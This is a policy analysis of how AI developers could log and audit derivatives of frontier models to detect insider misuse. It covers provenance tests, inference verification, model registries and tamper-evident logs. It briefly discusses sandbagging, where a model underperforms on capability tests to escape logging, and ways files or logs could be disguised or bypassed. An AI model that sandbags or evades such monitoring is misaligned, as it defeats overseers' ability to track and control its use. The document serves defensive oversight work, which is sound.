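The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the average gap at 8 points on its own index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It earlier estimated the gap at 3 months and 7 points. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index of cyber benchmarks, on which the leading open-weight model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

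The length of the task matters too. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, the model did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched only a model from seven months earlier. A serious plot would probably involve long tasks, so a baseline taken from short ones could make a derivative look less exceptional than it is.

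In biology, the gap between open and closed models has at times been very small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that gpt-oss-120b was 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Estimates of open models' general lag at the time ranged from six months to a year. A single baseline for all subjects would therefore have been wrong for biology, hacking or both.

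None of these figures includes models that developers keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which are the originals that matter most for a logging rule. A private model's lead can be large but brief. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. One was in Claude Mythos Preview, from the family that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, and another was in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling that month.

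### A baseline that keeps rising

Any fixed score threshold will soon be out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In late October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was close to the top of Epoch AI's index with a score of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, the record was 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

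Open-weight models improve in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew to 93 days because nobody released a better open model for a month. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle". A rule should therefore refer to the best downloadable model on the date of the test, rather than to a number or model chosen when the rule was written.

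In the hacking example, the derivative that scored 71 has a retention of 0.70 while the best public model scores 50. If a new public model scores 60, retention drops to 0.55, and if one scores 71, it drops to zero. At that point, the unchanged derivative no longer gives an insider a special advantage in hacking.

This puts a rough limit on how long the logging would last. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and open-weight models catch up four to seven months after it goes on sale, the company would have to log the model's ordinary copies for seven to ten months. Copies that someone has improved in a particular domain would have to be logged for longer.

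It may be wise to keep logging a derivative for a little while after the public model catches up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the effects of releasing model weights, distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time people need to switch to a substitute, and the attacks or defences they actually carry out. When a strong open-weight model appears, a ministry's staff still have to install it, find the flaws in their systems and fix them before the ministry becomes harder to hack.

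The baseline also doesn't account for scale, and insiders have more chips than almost anyone else. Forethought expects AI companies could run millions of copies of an advanced model by 2030. An insider running 100,000 copies of a model that is no better than a public one still has an advantage over outsiders. An exemption should therefore lapse when someone uses an exempt model on an unusually large scale.

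### Why a low score proves little

Suppose a tester finds that a derivative scores 47 and the best downloadable model scores 50. The difference may be noise. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, but their confidence intervals are each more than 10 points wide and overlap. A careful rule would compare the top of the derivative's range with the downloadable model's score. If the derivative's true score could be as high as 52, the developer should keep logging.

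A more serious error is weak elicitation, where testers fail to get the best out of a model, for example by using poor prompts, giving it too little time or leaving out tools it needs. The European Commission's Code requires testers to match what the relevant misusers could achieve, if necessary by fine-tuning the model. That standard is very high when the possible misusers are a frontier developer's own senior staff, because few people know better how to get the most from the model.

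Good testing is also slow. The same Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks. If logging began only after a test, a new copy would therefore go unlogged for about a month.

Some models underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the Code, developers should minimise this risk, but nobody can yet rule it out. Sandbagging is a particular problem here because models that score low enough are not logged. Developers usually want their models to do well in capability tests, but an insider who wanted an unlogged model would want it to do badly.

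A high test score is better evidence that a derivative is capable than a low score is that it is weak. Solving hard problems it has never seen shows that a model is capable, but a model that fails may have refused, lacked a tool or held back, rather than being incapable. This matters because exempting a derivative from logging depends on evidence that it is weak.

A model's size and the range of its possible outputs are better evidence of weakness. Suppose the email sorter has 100 million weights, one five-thousandth as many as a 500-billion-weight teacher, and can output only 12 labels. No prompt will get it to plan a coup. A rule could exempt models that are below a certain size or have outputs this restricted. Checking whether a model qualifies would take a quick inspection of the file and no capability tests. Small models keep improving, so someone would need to review the size limit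 every year or so.

### Many weak models together

Several exempt models, or many runs of one, might together do what none could do alone. Suppose a derivative succeeds at a hacking task only 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, 50 would give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. But repeated attempts work well when success is easy to recognise, for example by running a program to see whether it breaks into a test computer.

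Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of how far extra inference can make up for less training. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to answer a request is typically worth about 100 times more training, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and programming, the gains continue for longer, and a 100,000-fold to million-fold increase can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. The estimates predate most of today's reasoning models, which already use a lot of inference, so the remaining gains may be smaller.

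Users can also split a job among models with different strengths. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* suggests sending each stage of its cyber-defence work to the model that does it best. An insider could do the same with five specialised models that are each exempt from logging.

Outsiders can use these methods too, so for a fair comparison, testers should give the derivative and the public model the same number of attempts and the same tools. They should also test exempt models together if staff normally run them together. This testing won't catch every combination, which is another reason to limit how much anyone can use an exempt model before logging starts again.

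### Who runs the test

Under the EU's procedure, the developer picks the reference model, runs the benchmarks and decides whether its own model is similarly safe. If it decides that it is, the model doesn't need independent testing, though the developer must justify the decision in its report to the AI Office. This is a poor way to supervise the people in charge of the company, though it might be good enough for a company with no motive to understate what its product can do.

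Before a derivative is exempted from logging, an outside tester should test the actual file with questions the developer hasn't seen. The tester needs a version that doesn't refuse requests, or the ability to remove the refusals. The developer could supply the computers and engineers, but shouldn't be able to choose which results count.

The exemption should then name that one file by its digest. Even a small change to a file changes its digest, so if anyone fine-tunes the file, merges it with another or adds an adapter, the exemption ends and logging resumes.

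If a reference model stops qualifying, the Code gives the developer six months to find a new one or take on the full duties. Six months would be far too long for logging, because a company that already logs its other models can add one more in a day or so.

### Logged by descent unless shown to be weak

Under the combined rule, a developer would log every model made from a logged model's weights, or deliberately trained on its outputs, as soon as the file exists. The developer could stop logging a model if its file is below the size limit, or if an outside tester finds that it is no better than the best downloadable model in any listed domain, even at the top of its likely performance range. The exemption would end if anyone changed the file or used it very heavily.

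| Hard case | Log if training adds 15% | Log all descendants | Log if tests show a lead over public models | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | No | Yes | After testing | Yes, from the start |
| 1% fine-tune without refusals | No | Yes | After testing | Yes, from the start |
| Student that is good only at hacking | No | Yes | Only if testers score each domain | Yes, from the start |
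| Badly rounded 2-bit copy | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, until a tester shows it is weak |
| Email sorter trained on the original's answers | No | Yes, needlessly | No | No, because of its size |
| Equally strong model trained from scratch | No | No | After testing | No, unless the developer lists it separately |

The combined rule doesn't cover the last case, because it applies only to derivatives of listed models. A new model trained from scratch isn't a derivative, so the company has to add it to the list for some other reason, such as its total training computation or its scores.

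Needless logging wastes money and staff time, but wrongly exempting a derivative could leave a plot with no record at all. Whether the extra logging is worthwhile depends on how these harms compare. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to log one derivative, and that the log would prevent $10 billion of damage if someone used that derivative in a serious plot. Logging would then be worthwhile if the chance of such a plot were above 1 in 200,000 a year. Nobody knows the real chance, and a log wouldn't stop every plot, but logging a strong copy could still be worthwhile even if these figures were wrong by a large factor.

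By the same calculation, logging trivial models isn't worth the cost. Logging 2,000 email sorters at that price would cost $100 million a year and provide almost no protection. The size exemption therefore matters more in practice than the test-based one, because it would remove most of the needless logging without anyone having to trust a low test score. Few copies of a frontier model would qualify for the test-based exemption before open-weight models caught up, which seems right.

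Logging could also cost much less per model, because storing a record costs less than reading it. The million programming answers in the earlier distillation example come to roughly 40 gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Most of the expense comes from protecting and reviewing the logs. A developer could keep full logs for every derivative above the size limit but have people review only those of the strongest ones, and go back to the others if something looked wrong.

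Under the rule, a researcher can use a new fine-tune immediately, which matters because someone who makes 30 in a week can't wait a month for a decision on each. Until that decision, her requests are recorded, as they would have been if she had used the original model. Developers might object, with some justification, that this treats routine research as suspect until proven otherwise, but the recording is the only consequence.

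A harder objection is that the rule covers only known derivatives. The developer bears the burden of proof only once everyone agrees that a file came from a logged model. An insider who says that a file is unrelated to any logged model doesn't need an exemption, and somebody else would have to show that the claim is false.

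## Can an auditor tell that a model is a derivative, or which model produced an output?

An auditor who is given the model or the output can usually tell. Statistical tests recognise most fine-tuned and quantized copies, though they miss some and raise false alarms. Tests for distilled models are newer and less reliable. An auditor who has the weights can also repeat part of the computation to check whether a logged output came from the model named in the log.

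### Comparing the weights

The simplest test of descent is to measure how far apart two sets of weights are. The fine-tune in *Altair-Nidhogg*, described earlier, moved a model's weights by less than half a percent of their total size. Two models of equal size trained from different random weights would have nearly uncorrelated weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between them would be roughly √(1² + 1²), or 1.4, times the size of either one. Rounding the weights to 4 bits moves them further than this fine-tune did, but only by perhaps a tenth of their total size.

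An auditor who has both files hardly needs statistics when the gaps are this wide. But the comparison requires two models of the same shape, so it works less well if a developer has added or removed layers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods based on a model's internals, such as the intermediate values it computes or the distribution of weights in one part of the network.

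Most published tests don't use the weights, because researchers designed them for cases where one company suspects another of copying its model and can only send the suspect model prompts. An auditor of insiders should be able to get better access. But a developer might refuse to let an outsider handle its weights, and the auditor would then need a test based on the model's behaviour.

### Comparing the answers

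A fine-tuned copy often continues an unfamiliar sentence with the same word as its parent, because fine-tuning usually changes only part of what a model does. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a provenance test on this. The tester sends both models the same random prompts and calculates

μ = prompts on which both models choose the same next token / all prompts

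The tester avoids prompts like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way.

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester compares the suspect with several control models that are certainly not its parents. Suppose that over 3,000 prompts the suspect agrees with its supposed parent 48% of the time and with the closest control 31% of the time. That difference is about 14 standard errors, far too large to be chance. If the figures were 32% and 31%, the difference would be less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The suspect has to agree with its supposed parent more than with any control, and the more controls there are, the stronger the evidence must be.

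Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives (its recall). Precision was close to 100% when the tester named one suspected parent in advance. That version suits a logging rule because the auditor already knows which original models are on the rule's list.

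Sending more prompts made precision worse. With 100,000 prompts, even a one-point lead over the controls would be statistically significant, but a lead that small may only reflect similar training data. This is a serious problem inside a single company, where models that don't descend from each other may still share most of their training data. Using only four randomly chosen controls also lowered precision, to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set. An auditor should therefore take the controls from the developer's own unrelated models, if the developer has enough of them.

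Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, replaced random prompts with ones designed for a particular original. For each prompt they pick two tokens, then adjust the wording until the original slightly prefers one of them and gives little probability to anything else. An unrelated model has no particular reason to share such a narrow preference, but a copy usually inherits it. About 300 of these prompts make up a fingerprint. A suspect model counts as a derivative if it shares more of the preferences than

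threshold = μ + z · σ

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the agreement among models known to be unrelated, and z sets how cautious the test is.

Hu and colleagues tested 463 fine-tuned or otherwise further-trained models and 230 quantized ones, all derived from five originals with up to 8 billion weights. When they could see only the tokens a suspect model chose, they recognised 87% to 96% of the further-trained models and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the original. They wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The method also worked on originals with 14 and 20 billion weights. For an 8-billion-weight original, making the fingerprint took about 60 GPU-hours. Checking a suspect then took 14 seconds if the tester could see its token probabilities, so an auditor could check 1,000 such models in about four hours on one chip, plus loading time.

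The copies that this test missed had mostly become much worse at general tasks. Missed versions of one Mistral model, for example, had lost about 20% on common benchmarks. This is only partly reassuring, because a copy trained hard for a single purpose, such as hacking, might also lose general ability, and could then be hard to recognise but well worth logging.

### Twenty derivatives among a thousand models

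Suppose a developer has 1,000 stored models, of which 20 descend from a logged original. An auditor tests them all with a method that recognises 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, rates within the range of Hu and colleagues' results. The test finds 17 of the 20 derivatives but also flags about 10 of the 980 unrelated models, so more than a third of the roughly 27 flags are wrong.

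The same test looks much better when derivatives are common:

| True derivatives among 1,000 models | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 85 | 15 | 9 | 90% |
| 500 | 425 | 75 | 5 | 99% |

An auditor therefore can't assume that a published precision figure applies to a developer's stored models, because the mix of models will be different. If a company makes most of its models from a few originals, most flags might be correct.

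Ten false alarms would be manageable, because the auditor could compare weights or read the training records for all 27 flagged models. The three missed models matter more, because nobody would check them again. An auditor should usually set the test to flag more models and accept the extra work. If recall rose to 95% and false positives to 5%, the test would find 19 derivatives and raise 49 false alarms.

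The risk of a false match also grows with the number of possible parents. If an auditor tests a new model against each of a developer's 50 logged originals, and each test has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Qiu and colleagues found that several existing methods became less accurate in this way as they added candidates.

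Their own method tests all the candidates together. It checks whether the candidate closest to the suspect is closer than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the check on the rest, until no remaining candidate stands out. Given enough prompts and some standard statistical assumptions, the list has at least a 95% chance of including every true ancestor in the pool. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

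This helps an auditor trace a chain of fine-tunes back through its intermediate versions. But the guarantee covers only ancestors that the auditor thought to include. Qiu and colleagues' standard setting used 100,000 prompts, and their 455 test models had at most 3 billion weights each. Like the other tests of copies, this one has yet to be tried on frontier-size models.

### Students and their teachers

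None of these tests reliably finds distilled students. They detect the close resemblance that comes from starting with the parent's weights, and their test sets consisted of fine-tuned, quantized and similar copies. Comparing weights would link a student to the smaller model it started from but not to its teacher.

A student does pick up some of its teacher's habits. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that sentence patterns were a better clue to the teacher than the overall similarity of the two models' answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked instead at how the student had changed. They take text written by a candidate teacher and calculate

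score = loss under the earlier checkpoint − loss under the student

The loss is lower when a model predicts the text better. If a passage from one candidate teacher has a loss of 1.4 under the earlier checkpoint and 0.9 under the student, the score is 0.5. If the loss on another candidate's text falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, the score is 0.2, and the first candidate is more likely to be the teacher.

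This method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues had trained. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models distilled from it. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But on the public models, the method failed completely when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's full reasoning, but an auditor working with the developer could ask for it.

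An auditor has a harder time deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues' method got this right 83% of the time for new students of teachers it had seen, but only 61% for new teachers. A developer could reduce this problem by training a few small students from each new logged model and using them to calibrate the test.

An earlier checkpoint may be unavailable, or may be the wrong one. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, and looks for a candidate teacher whose patterns are unusually close to the student's. The method correctly identified R1 as the teacher in tests on 12 public models that various groups had trained further after the original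 distillation. On mathematics prompts, Rawat and colleagues' method also identified R1 for all 12 when it had the checkpoint from before distillation, but for only 3 when it had one from afterwards, so developers have reason to keep the earlier checkpoint.

Jang and colleagues' test is much worse at identifying the exact teacher when the candidates include its close relatives. Nearly all of a frontier developer's models are close relatives of one another. This may not matter if all the likely teachers are on the logging list, because the student would count as a derivative whichever one taught it. It would matter if only some of the relatives were on the list. Jang and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning can make a teacher unidentifiable, so failing to find a teacher isn't evidence that there was none.

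A positive result can't show whether someone deliberately trained the student on a teacher's answers or used a web dataset that happened to contain them. An auditor would need the developer's training records to find out.

All these tests are less reliable if someone has altered a model to disguise its origin, so a negative result shouldn't be enough to exempt the model from logging.

### Did the named model write this?

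Even if a developer had a perfect list of derivatives, its log entries could still name the wrong one. Such mismatches are common among companies that serve open-weight models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the Llama services deviated from the reference weights.

Customers usually have only the text as evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that estimates what share of answers came from a different model. The estimate was 53% when a service had replaced the model for every request and 4% when it had only changed the temperature. The test seriously understated the replacement but distinguished it from a harmless change of settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers the harder case where only some requests go to a substitute, and warns that an auditor can easily mistake a service's undocumented settings for a different model.

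An auditor with the declared weights can repeat the computation, which researchers call inference verification. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, start from the way that common software chooses each token. The model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

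The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the log records the seed and the settings, the auditor can generate the same random numbers, run the declared model over the logged text and see which tokens it would have picked. This takes less computing than generating the text did, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speed-up at three to five times, so rechecking 1% of all output would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the computing used.

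The two runs won't match perfectly, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps two decimal places and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, both small numbers are rounded away and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small ones first, it gets 0.008, which it rounds to 0.01, and the total is 1.01. Chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling together. Karvonen and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

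They solve this by measuring how large each disagreement is. If the log has "Sydney" where the auditor's run gives "Canberra" a total of 5.31 and "Sydney" 5.29, the difference could easily be rounding. If "Sydney" has a total of 2.00, rounding probably isn't the cause. In experiments with three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could tell a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from different kinds of chip, a temperature change of 0.1 was hard to detect in one of the models.

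Karvonen and colleagues didn't report results for fine-tuned copies. A copy that no longer refuses requests might write much the same text as the original on ordinary ones, so the sample should include some requests that the original would refuse.

Saving a short summary of the model's internal state with each log entry makes the check far more sensitive. With such summaries, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to recognise a 4-bit copy. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier scheme of this kind, detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own experiments, though Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold fails for small changes such as quantization. The summaries confirm that the declared model processed a text but not that it generated it, so an auditor still needs the token check.

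### Removing the rounding noise

Some of the uncertainty may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two runs agree to the last bit if they use the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests. Most of these rarely change while a service is running. The number of simultaneous requests does change, but recording it takes only one whole number for each step of the computation. Bit-exact agreement failed only for a few quantized models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

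The auditor may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of several types of NVIDIA chip running a model with 4 billion weights. If this works at frontier scale, the auditor could pass or fail each log entry instead of judging whether a difference is large enough to be suspicious. A lightly fine-tuned copy would then be much easier to distinguish from the original, provided the log kept some of the model's internal numbers as well as its text.

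*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also applies recomputation to fine-tuning. The developer records intermediate results during a declared training run, and the checker repeats selected parts of the run inside protected hardware. This could give direct evidence that a new file came from a particular parent, which is better than inferring it from resemblance, but the developer must record the run as it happens.

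Random checks work best against widespread errors. If 1% of log entries name the wrong model, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance is 0.03%. As Forethought pointed out, one response might be enough to cause a catastrophe in some military uses, so the auditor should check every entry from the most sensitive accounts and sample the rest.

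### Anthropic's prototype

At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, has started to build such a system. The 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that runs on the company's production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic also began signing all its internal token traffic.

A digital signature is a short code that a computer calculates from a message with a secret key. If someone without the key changes the message, the signature check fails. Signing therefore exposes changes made to the text between the model and the user or the log, while recomputation tests whether the right weights produced it. Anthropic says signing has already caught one extremely rare and benign glitch, which suggests the checks work on real traffic. The company gives no error rates for the prototype and doesn't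 say how it performs on fine-tuned copies.

Anthropic used to call the project "provable inference" and now calls it "inference verification", because it thinks several methods can give high assurance, not only formal proof. The change seems sensible because, according to Karvonen and colleagues, mathematically proving a model's computation would take weeks for a single 2,000-token answer.

These checks require the model's weights, so outside auditors depend on the developer for access. If the developer also runs the checking system and holds the signing keys, its leaders could interfere with both. An auditor should at least choose which entries to check and run the comparison on a machine that the developer doesn't control.

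### Models that the auditor never sees

Suppose the safety researcher's fine-tune from the first example isn't on the developer's list of models. The auditor tests the descent of every model on the list, recomputes a sample of the log, and finds no errors, even though the researcher and her colleagues are still using the fine-tune on the research cluster. Neither provenance tests nor inference verification can show that no other model exists, because the first needs a model to examine and the second needs an output that someone claims came from a particular model.

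If an employee's report contained AI-written text that matched no log entry and didn't look like the work of any listed model, the auditor would have reason to ask what had written it. But the employee might have edited the text, or used another company's model for innocent reasons. To find out whether the list of models is complete, the auditor would need registries and lineage records that cover every file from the moment it is created, and a way to check them against what the developer's chips and storage hold.

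## How could custody and logging be extended to every derivative?

A developer could log every derivative by refusing to run any model that isn't in a central registry. The developer's computers would add each new model to the registry automatically, along with the models it came from. Most of the parts already exist. OpenAI checks research jobs against a central system before its models answer them, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to keep a registry of where they store weights. But the Code's registry doesn't record which models each model came from, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's published plans contain little about derivatives.

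### A registry of every copy

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the security measures the EU expects for unreleased weights. A developer should keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where it stores these weights, to account for every copy. It should get an alert when someone copies weights to a device it doesn't manage. It should also encrypt the files, decrypt them only for legitimate use, and check at least every six months which people and software have access.

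Encryption is useful for logging as well as for preventing theft. If the weights are unreadable without a key, and only one internal service hands out keys, then every job that uses a model has to request a key from that service first. The service can record who requested the key, for which file, and for what job.

The Code's registry is an incomplete basis for logging. It lists where files are, but not what they were made from or who ran them. It should include quantized and fine-tuned copies, because the Code counts a model's versions as part of the model, but a distilled student model may be too small to qualify. The measures against insiders, such as background checks and integrity tests, are mainly meant to stop people from stealing weights or sabotaging training, and a chief executive who runs a model on the company's own servers is doing neither.

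A registry built for logging would also need to record each model's digest, all its locations, its parent and teacher models, the job that created it, the person who started that job, and whether the model is exempt from logging.

Developers can protect these entries with digital signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool that calculates a digest of each model file and signs the list of digests. Common formats for listing software components, such as SPDX and CycloneDX, also have fields for models and training data.

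But if a researcher types "none" in the box for parents, the signature will protect that false entry just as well as it would a correct one. The list of parents therefore has to come from the computers' own records of what each job read and wrote.

### Recording parents and teachers

A derivative's parent models are fairly easy to record. When a job requests the key to a registered model, the key service logs the request. If the same job later saves new weights, the storage system creates an entry for them and lists as parents all the registered models the job read.

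This would wrongly record some models as parents, because a job might read a model only to compare it with the one it was training. Staff could ask to remove such a link, and a second person would have to approve. It's better to start with too many links than too few, because an unnecessary link adds some logging, but a missing one leaves a model and everything later made from it out of the log.

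Small error rates compound over generations. If the system misses 2% of links, a chain of ten links has an 82% chance of being complete (0.98¹⁰). Provenance tests are a backup because they compare a model directly with the logged original, however many links are missing in between. The registry should also keep an entry after someone deletes the file it describes. Otherwise, routine deletion of old checkpoints would remove the records that connect later models to their ancestors.

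A distilled model's teacher is harder to record because the student's training job reads text, which could have come from anywhere. The system that runs the teacher could label each answer with the teacher's digest, and software that collects the answers into a dataset could keep the labels. The registry entry for any training job that read the dataset would then include the teacher's name.

On-policy distillation is easier to trace. The student's training job has to call the teacher while it runs, so the teacher's log can record the job's ID with each request.

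Labels are easy to lose when people copy text between files, so developers shouldn't rely on them alone. Anyone who starts a sizeable training run should also have to declare its teacher models, and an auditor could compare the declarations with large batches of requests in those models' logs. The EU Code already asks for a little of this information. Samwald and colleagues specify that a developer's report to the AI Office should describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and which versions are on the market or in use.

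### Refusing to run unregistered models

A registry is of little use for logging if staff can run models that aren't in it. The software that runs models should therefore look up the digest of every file before loading it, including adapters. It should start a log and load the files only if every file is in the registry.

OpenAI has built something close to this for research jobs. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job that runs a model, including jobs that generate training material, test models or process data. When one model's answers become another's training data, it usually happens in these jobs, so the system would also be a good place to record teacher models.

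凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. Monitoring software sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of past permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it instant.

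Control Room's most useful feature for logging is that it fails closed, which means that if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the models stop answering until it is working again. A logging system built the same way would partly address the worry that a leader could switch it off, because doing so would also stop the models.

OpenAI built Control Room to stop dangerous jobs, and public descriptions of it discuss which jobs are allowed to run rather than which models the weights came from. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other jobs. Until that is done, it's unclear whether a job that runs a small distilled model would count as frontier research.

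A system like this also controls only the computers connected to it. To find out whether anything else is running, an auditor would have to compare the log with what the chips were doing. Company-wide totals aren't precise enough to reveal a single copy. Suppose a 4-bit copy of a 500-billion-weight model takes up about 258 gigabytes and runs on four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. It would use 672 chip-hours a week, or 0.004% of the 16.8 million available to a developer with 100,000 chips. The auditor would need a list of jobs for each machine and an explanation for any machine that was busy when no job was listed.

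### Keeping the log out of reach

The people whose use is logged shouldn't be able to edit the log. One standard protection is a hash chain, which calculates a new digest for each entry from the entry itself and the digest before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the bars join the two pieces of text. If someone changes entry 500, its digest and every later digest change. The developer could send the latest digest to an outside organisation every few minutes. Anyone who then rewrote an old entry would produce a chain that no longer matched the digests already sent.

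A hash chain exposes later changes, but it doesn't restore a deleted entry or reveal one that the software never wrote. The outside organisation should therefore also receive an encrypted copy of each entry as it is made. Each machine should number its entries consecutively so that gaps are obvious. A different company or public body could hold the key, so that no organisation could read the log alone.

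### A quantized copy and a student

Suppose an engineer makes a 4-bit copy of the original model. Her job requests the original's key and saves new weights, so the storage system registers the copy with the original as its parent. When she loads the copy, the software finds its digest in the registry, finds that it descends from a logged model, and records the requests she sends it. When a colleague copies the file to another data centre, the registry adds that location. If he later runs it with an adapter, the log lists the digests of both the copy and the adapter.

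She didn't have to fill in a form, and nobody had to decide whether a 4-bit copy is "the same model". If the developer wanted to stop logging the copy, an outside tester would first have to show that it was weak enough.

The student in the earlier distillation example takes more steps to make. In March, a pipeline collects the original's answers to a million programming problems and labels them with the original's digest. In April, a training job reads the answers and the weights of a small public model. The registry lists the public model as the parent and the original as the teacher. If the registry omitted the teacher, the student would look like a fine-tune of a model that anyone can download, and nobody would need to log the student.

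This time, the log also has the May request about the ministry's software and the name of the person who made it. A reviewer can check whether that person has a contract with the ministry or another reason to ask. If an engineer later quantizes the student, the new copy will be linked to the original through the student.

| | 4-bit copy | Student |
|---|---|---|
| What the job read | The original's weights | A public model's weights and a million saved answers |
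| Parent | The original | The public model |
| Teacher | None | The original |
| Most likely error in the registry | The job ran outside the registered system | The answers lost their labels |
| Backup check | Compare the weights | Test for distillation and read the training records |

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has set a public goal of moving towards an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It wants central records of all its critical AI development activities, and plans to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

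Of the two companies' published goals, this one comes closest to the scheme described here, but the phrase "critical AI development" is vague. It probably includes a large training run but might not include an afternoon spent making a 4-bit copy. Asking a finished model to plan a political campaign isn't AI development, so complete development records could still leave out that conversation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that goals like this aren't hard commitments, although the company will openly grade its progress. They can change for sensible reasons. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it no longer routinely ran a check on its post-training data, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That standard is reasonable for most quality checks, but a safeguard against a rare plot will also find nothing in most years, so a company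 that applied the same standard to it would probably drop it.

Version 3.4 of the policy also contains the strongest language about insiders. Anthropic recommends that once AI can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, developers be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover unauthorised changes to models and internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products. Making that argument will probably require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

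Modification of models is clearly relevant to derivatives, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. An appendix makes an exception. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument along these lines, and will delay development as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. Forethought considers exclusive access most dangerous in this same situation, so the promise applies at the right time, although Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead.

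Anthropic has made a firmer promise to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A fine-tuned copy that is as capable as its parent but no longer refuses requests wouldn't normally meet that test, because it adds little to those two risks, even if it greatly increases the risk of insider misuse.

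### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes controls on access to unreleased weights, such as approval by several people and detailed logging, and mentions monitoring staff activity for anomalies. OpenAI published it as its framework under California's SB 53, so the law requires the company to follow it.

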